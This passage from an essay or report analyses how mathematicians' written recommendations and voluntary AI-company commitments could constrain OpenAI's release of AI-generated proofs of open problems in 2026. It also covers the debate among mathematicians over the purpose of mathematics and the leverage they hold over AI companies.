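For clause 3, the cheapest plan is to have a model write two polished lectures and find two postdocs willing to rehearse them before a friendly audience. STOC's author videos have the same weakness. Unprepared questions would make this much harder, and Harvard CMSA reports that the mathematicians at the October summit also valued authors' ability to summarise their work clearly and answer technical questions. The repair is therefore to add:

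The panel chooses questioners with no ties to the company or the speakers. The questioners ask how the argument would change if its assumptions changed. Afterwards, a doctoral student in the field who has studied the speakers' written account explains the main idea to the panel.

The student has the same role that residents had in the Australian inspections. A speaker might bluff a panel of experts, but would find it hard to bluff through somebody else. But nobody can make mathematicians study a proof that bores them, so the money may go unspent. It would help if departments gave credit, in hiring and promotion, for turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics, as the summit's participants suggested.

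These repairs leave the problem of the conditional request, since a company could still refuse clause 1 and advertise that it had met the other two. A first attempt to prevent this might read:

> Clauses 2 and 3 limit the damage from results that a company obtained without meeting clause 1. A company that refuses clause 1 has not followed these recommendations, even if it meets every other clause. It begins each release with the words: "We obtained this result on a model closed to other mathematicians, after they had asked companies not to do so."

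If a company already had the results when mathematicians made the request, the opening sentence would give the date instead, because the company had no request to refuse when it got them.

A company's lawyers would see at once that the clause depends on the company to embarrass itself. It could leave out the sentence and write that it had "drawn on" the recommendations, as OpenAI truthfully did in October. It would then be in breach of the clause, but most readers would never know. The repair is to have somebody else make the statement:

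> The panel publishes a record for each company. The record begins with any refusal of clause 1 and the company's reason, which does not change the entry. The repository that holds the company's papers links to this record at the top of each paper.

This keeps the useful part of comply or explain. OpenAI could make its case for testing internal models, and might persuade readers, but its explanation would not count as compliance. To avoid the label, it would have to keep its papers out of the repository, which would plainly breach AGMAI's request for independent deposit.

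The panel would review all three clauses on 31 December 2027. Before then it would publish how many of the selected results people had learned to explain, and how long formalisation had taken. By then, 90 days may look far too generous. If the panel failed to meet, the clauses would stay in force, so a company would gain nothing by delaying the review.

A determined company would find gaps in the repaired clauses too. It might release a thousand minor results to exhaust the panel, or hire every specialist in a small field so that none could serve as a questioner. The drafters could add a sentence to block each move, but the norm would eventually become as long and detailed as the American nursing-home regulations. It would be better to stop after one round of repairs and let the panel decide the remaining cases by asking whether the company has served the goal.

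## Would better wording have changed what happened?

AGMAI's recommendations were requests, which OpenAI could have declined even if the wording had left no loopholes. They also came after OpenAI's model had solved more than 100 open problems, so no wording could have kept those problems open. The Leiden Declaration appeared early enough to matter, but it asked companies for almost nothing. Better wording from AGMAI could have changed only how OpenAI released its results and whether it went on testing new problems.

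### What a text can do without sanctions

Outsiders can measure a company against a written request, even if nobody can punish the company for ignoring it. AHM could accuse OpenAI of disregarding AGMAI because AGMAI had plainly asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. If AGMAI had only urged companies to respect mathematics, OpenAI could have agreed, and AHM would have had little to quote. Legislators can also borrow from voluntary texts, as California and the European Union did when they made parts of the Seoul pledge mandatory.

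The promises that AI companies made to the White House allow a larger test. Seven companies, including OpenAI, signed eight voluntary commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect model weights from theft and report their models' limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that they had kept these promises.

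The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and searched the companies' public documents up to the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled any disagreements. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, Anthropic second with 80%, and Apple last with 13%. Some indicators had very different results from others:

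| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence (of 16) |
|---|---:|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Set up or join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information about risks through such a forum | 7 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

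A missing point doesn't prove a company broke its promise. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against thieves. This may partly explain why 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

Still, precise wording doesn't seem to have made companies comply. The promise of a programme to detect insider threats is fairly specific, yet only Anthropic showed evidence of having one. Every company described what its models can do, which also helps to advertise them. A company's own interests seem to predict these results better than the clarity of the promise does.

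The promise about forums resembles the cases of means–ends decoupling described earlier. All 16 companies met it by joining the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, but Wang and colleagues could not tell whether its members shared information about risks there. They found evidence of such sharing for only seven companies, mostly through an industry association. The other nine may have joined the consortium without sharing any information about risks.

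Vague wording made the promises harder to judge. The two scorers initially disagreed about 117 of the 480 combinations, partly because the text was ambiguous. For instance, the companies had committed "generally" to protecting children. Meta earned the point for this commitment by working with child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

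The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful overall than any then available, so a company that never overtook the leaders could have signed it without taking on any obligations. The September version also closed this large gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best.

None of this shows that the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices fitted the text better. The companies had also chosen to sign. OpenAI never agreed to AGMAI's recommendations, so its good record on promises it made voluntarily is weak evidence of how it treats requests it dislikes.

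Someone also has to measure whether companies follow the text. Wang and colleagues cite a study of an older index that scores technology companies on how well they respect users' rights. Drawing on interviews with companies and civil-society groups, the study found that the scores had given campaigners clear, newsworthy information. AGMAI's recommendations could support a similar index, and more precise wording would make its scores harder to dispute.

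### OpenAI's power to decide

A simpler explanation is that OpenAI was free to do as it liked. AGMAI acknowledges that it has no decision-making power at any AI company.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the mathematics work in a podcast interview published on 29 October, Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026). TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz* quotes him as saying "we should not be sitting on a major fundamental science discovery". Landymore's *Sam Altman to Infuriated Mathematicians* (2026) reports that he acknowledged the disruption to mathematicians but said the work must continue. "I think, on net, the world deserves to understand how the universe works," he said, adding that he had "empathy for the method".

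Altman gives a good reason to publish a discovery, and AGMAI also wanted companies to release their results as soon as possible. His reason is a weaker one for continuing to search with a model that other mathematicians can't use. If the world deserves to understand the universe, it presumably also deserves an explanation it can follow. Landymore reports that OpenAI spent about $10 million on the Navier–Stokes problem alone, twice what it later pledged to help mathematicians evaluate AI-generated research.

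But power can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had no obligation to consult mathematicians and did so anyway. It wants scientists to use its models and experts to accept its proofs, so it has a reputation to protect. That gives mathematicians some influence over it, though evidently not enough to make it stop.

### Do mathematicians agree on the goal?

A norm can hardly bind a company to a goal that the norm's own supporters dispute. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, explained in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) that he agreed with much of the declaration and also thought mathematics was in crisis. But he objected to its claim that solving problems is only a tool for reaching understanding. In his view, mathematicians range from those who value understanding mainly as a means of solving problems to those who value problems mainly as a means of understanding.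 He didn't want to suggest to a large fraction of mathematicians, including himself, that their temperament was "wrong".

Gowers disclosed that he has contacts at OpenAI and free access to its best public models, but that the company has never paid him. He also runs a group at Cambridge that studies how people find proofs, partly so that computers can do the same. Language models succeeded without its insights, which removed one of the group's main motivations.

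Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, is much less worried. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, and that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. A verified machine proof would add to what they can use. He compares AI with satellite navigation, which gives people their position without the skill that finding longitude once required.

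The comparison works for somebody who only needs to use a theorem. But a sailor already knows what to ask, and Cohn argued that people who don't understand a subject often ask the wrong question. There is also some evidence that solving a problem can reduce interest in a field. Group theorists announced the classification of finite simple groups in 1983, somewhat prematurely. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* (Calegari, 2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari recalls that mathematicians then mostly turned elsewhere, although rich questions remained. Calegari is still hopeful, and writes that solving every problem in the Langlands program, a central part of number theory, would not finish the subject, just as the periodic table did not finish chemistry.

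In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Pachter (2026), a computational biologist who spent 18 years in Berkeley's mathematics department, says he thinks mathematicians have not served their stated goal either. The declaration calls students and ideas the profession's most precious resources, to be nurtured "with great care". Lior Pachter offers as counterexamples the careers of people whose work mattered to the Navier–Stokes problem or to neighbouring fields. Antisemitism kept Juliusz Schauder out of university posts in Poland, and mathematicians abroad later declined to help him escape the Nazis, who murdered him. Karen Uhlenbeck, who in 2019 became the first woman to win the Abel Prize, was told when she was looking for a job that "people did not hire women".

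These cases show that the profession treated people terribly, and it surely lost ideas as a result. They don't show that understanding is the wrong goal, or that OpenAI's releases serve it. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc whose response appears alongside Nguyen's, makes a more relevant criticism. He finds it strange to blame machines for becoming extremely good at producing papers when universities have spent decades rewarding people for how many they produce.

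Despite the disagreement, mathematicians still agreed on what to ask for. On 17 September, Gowers published his reasons for not signing, and four days later AGMAI named him as a member alongside Hairer, who had signed. Both could support asking for citations and readable proofs, whatever they thought the purpose of mathematical problems was. The request to stop testing is harder to agree on, because a mathematician who mainly wants to know whether a conjecture is true has something to lose if companies stop.

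### Advising or refusing

AHM believes that advising OpenAI helped the company. In its statement of 7 October, AHM points out that mathematicians had not asked for the work and urges them to "discontinue their work with OpenAI". The company's announcement supports part of this complaint. OpenAI mentioned its consultations with AGMAI in the second paragraph, before explaining how it was publishing the results. Readers who had never seen the recommendations learned that an independent group at a famous institute had helped, but not that the group had asked companies to stop. Without AGMAI, OpenAI would have had to defend the release on its own.

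Hairer had foreseen much of this. He conceded before the release that companies could ignore the group, that their publicity machine "dwarfs" anything mathematicians could produce, and that nine people could not represent such a divided profession. But he feared making mathematicians look like luddites, and he argued that AI had already raised difficult questions about credit and priority, which an "ostrich" approach would not answer. Buzzi replied that mathematicians would do better to organise themselves and learn what the new tools can do, but nine people giving advice don't prevent thousands of others from doing that.

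AGMAI has since shown that it can criticise the company it advises. Landymore reports that the group joined the criticism of the October release. When OpenAI gave its next results to selected experts, AGMAI objected again, in a statement that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon. The group expressed respect for those experts but said that "understanding should develop in the open, with everyone given the same access". OpenAI had said it was waiting for the Lean proofs. These were complete, so AGMAI saw no scientific reason for further delay.

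An adviser who can say this in public gives a company less legitimacy than a silent adviser would, though OpenAI reaches far more readers than AGMAI does. Refusal also works only if many people join in. In October, OpenAI had little trouble finding experts to work with, and participants at that month's summit wanted more partnerships with industry. If only AHM's supporters boycotted OpenAI, it would probably be left talking to the mathematicians who object least.

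### What changed between August and October

OpenAI changed its practice several times in these months, and no single explanation fits every change. In August it corrected an announcement that had overlooked other people's work. AGMAI didn't exist yet, so the specialists' public complaints probably prompted the correction. Mathematicians could evidently embarrass the company about missing citations without a new norm.

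The October release better supports the case for written norms. Several of OpenAI's disclosures, such as the number of problems it had attempted, closely matched what AGMAI had requested a week earlier, though the company might have made some of them anyway.

The same release shows that clearer wording might have added little. AGMAI had plainly asked for at least a summary of the model's reasoning "for each result released", but OpenAI published ten summaries for the whole batch. AGMAI had just as clearly asked for an independent repository, and OpenAI used its own. The request to stop testing is somewhat unclear about which models it covers, but OpenAI openly declined it instead of relying on that ambiguity.

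More precise wording might have affected funding. If AGMAI had suggested $20 million instead of "significant support", OpenAI's $5 million would have looked like a quarter of what mathematicians wanted. The company might have offered more, or it might have called $20 million unreasonable and still offered $5 million.

On 26 October OpenAI went beyond AGMAI's recommendations by giving up academic credit. It also went against them by handing its results to expert "shepherds", as Pearl reported, because AGMAI opposed giving some people earlier access than others. OpenAI may have been responding to the anger over its previous release. It also needed specialists to turn its manuscripts into mathematics that people could use, which gave those specialists some bargaining power.

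### What mathematicians can offer or withhold

Calegari calls OpenAI's October papers "atrociously written", but he thinks mathematicians should put their effort into hiring, publishing and training students, where they have much more control than they do over "trillion-dollar companies".

Medical editors made researchers register their trials by refusing to publish unregistered ones. Mathematics journals have less leverage over OpenAI, which can publish on GitHub and says it doesn't want academic credit. But they could require mathematicians who write up an AI system's proof to include the prompts and trace the earlier ideas behind it. Those mathematicians would then have to get the information from the company.

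**Hiring.** Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, thinks proofs were only ever a proxy. To replace them, he proposes in *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) that new and compelling "motivated explanations" get the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have had. The October summit also concluded that universities must change their incentives, and Harvard CMSA reports that the summit produced hiring suggestions that departments could adopt immediately. Such changes would not restrain a company, but they would give people a reason to study the proofs that companies release. Departments would still have to question candidates, because a model can help write an explanation too.

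**Prizes.** Withholding a medal won't affect a company that has given up credit, but prize committees can change what mathematicians work on. They already have wide discretion. Pachter recounts that the 1958 Fields Medal committee eliminated its favourite candidate, Friedrich Hirzebruch, because he seemed not to need further encouragement. A committee could use the same discretion to honour whoever best explains an AI-generated proof.

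Collaboration is probably the strongest leverage mathematicians have over the companies. The physicists OpenAI approached in October got it to hold back the model's text while they wrote up the work. But they negotiated for their own project, and AGMAI wanted everyone to have the same access. Experts could agree on common terms before they help, such as an independent repository, prompts for every result and simultaneous release to everyone. OpenAI could look for replacements, but only a few dozen people may know enough to explain a specialised proof. Experts may lose this advantage as models get better at explaining proofs.
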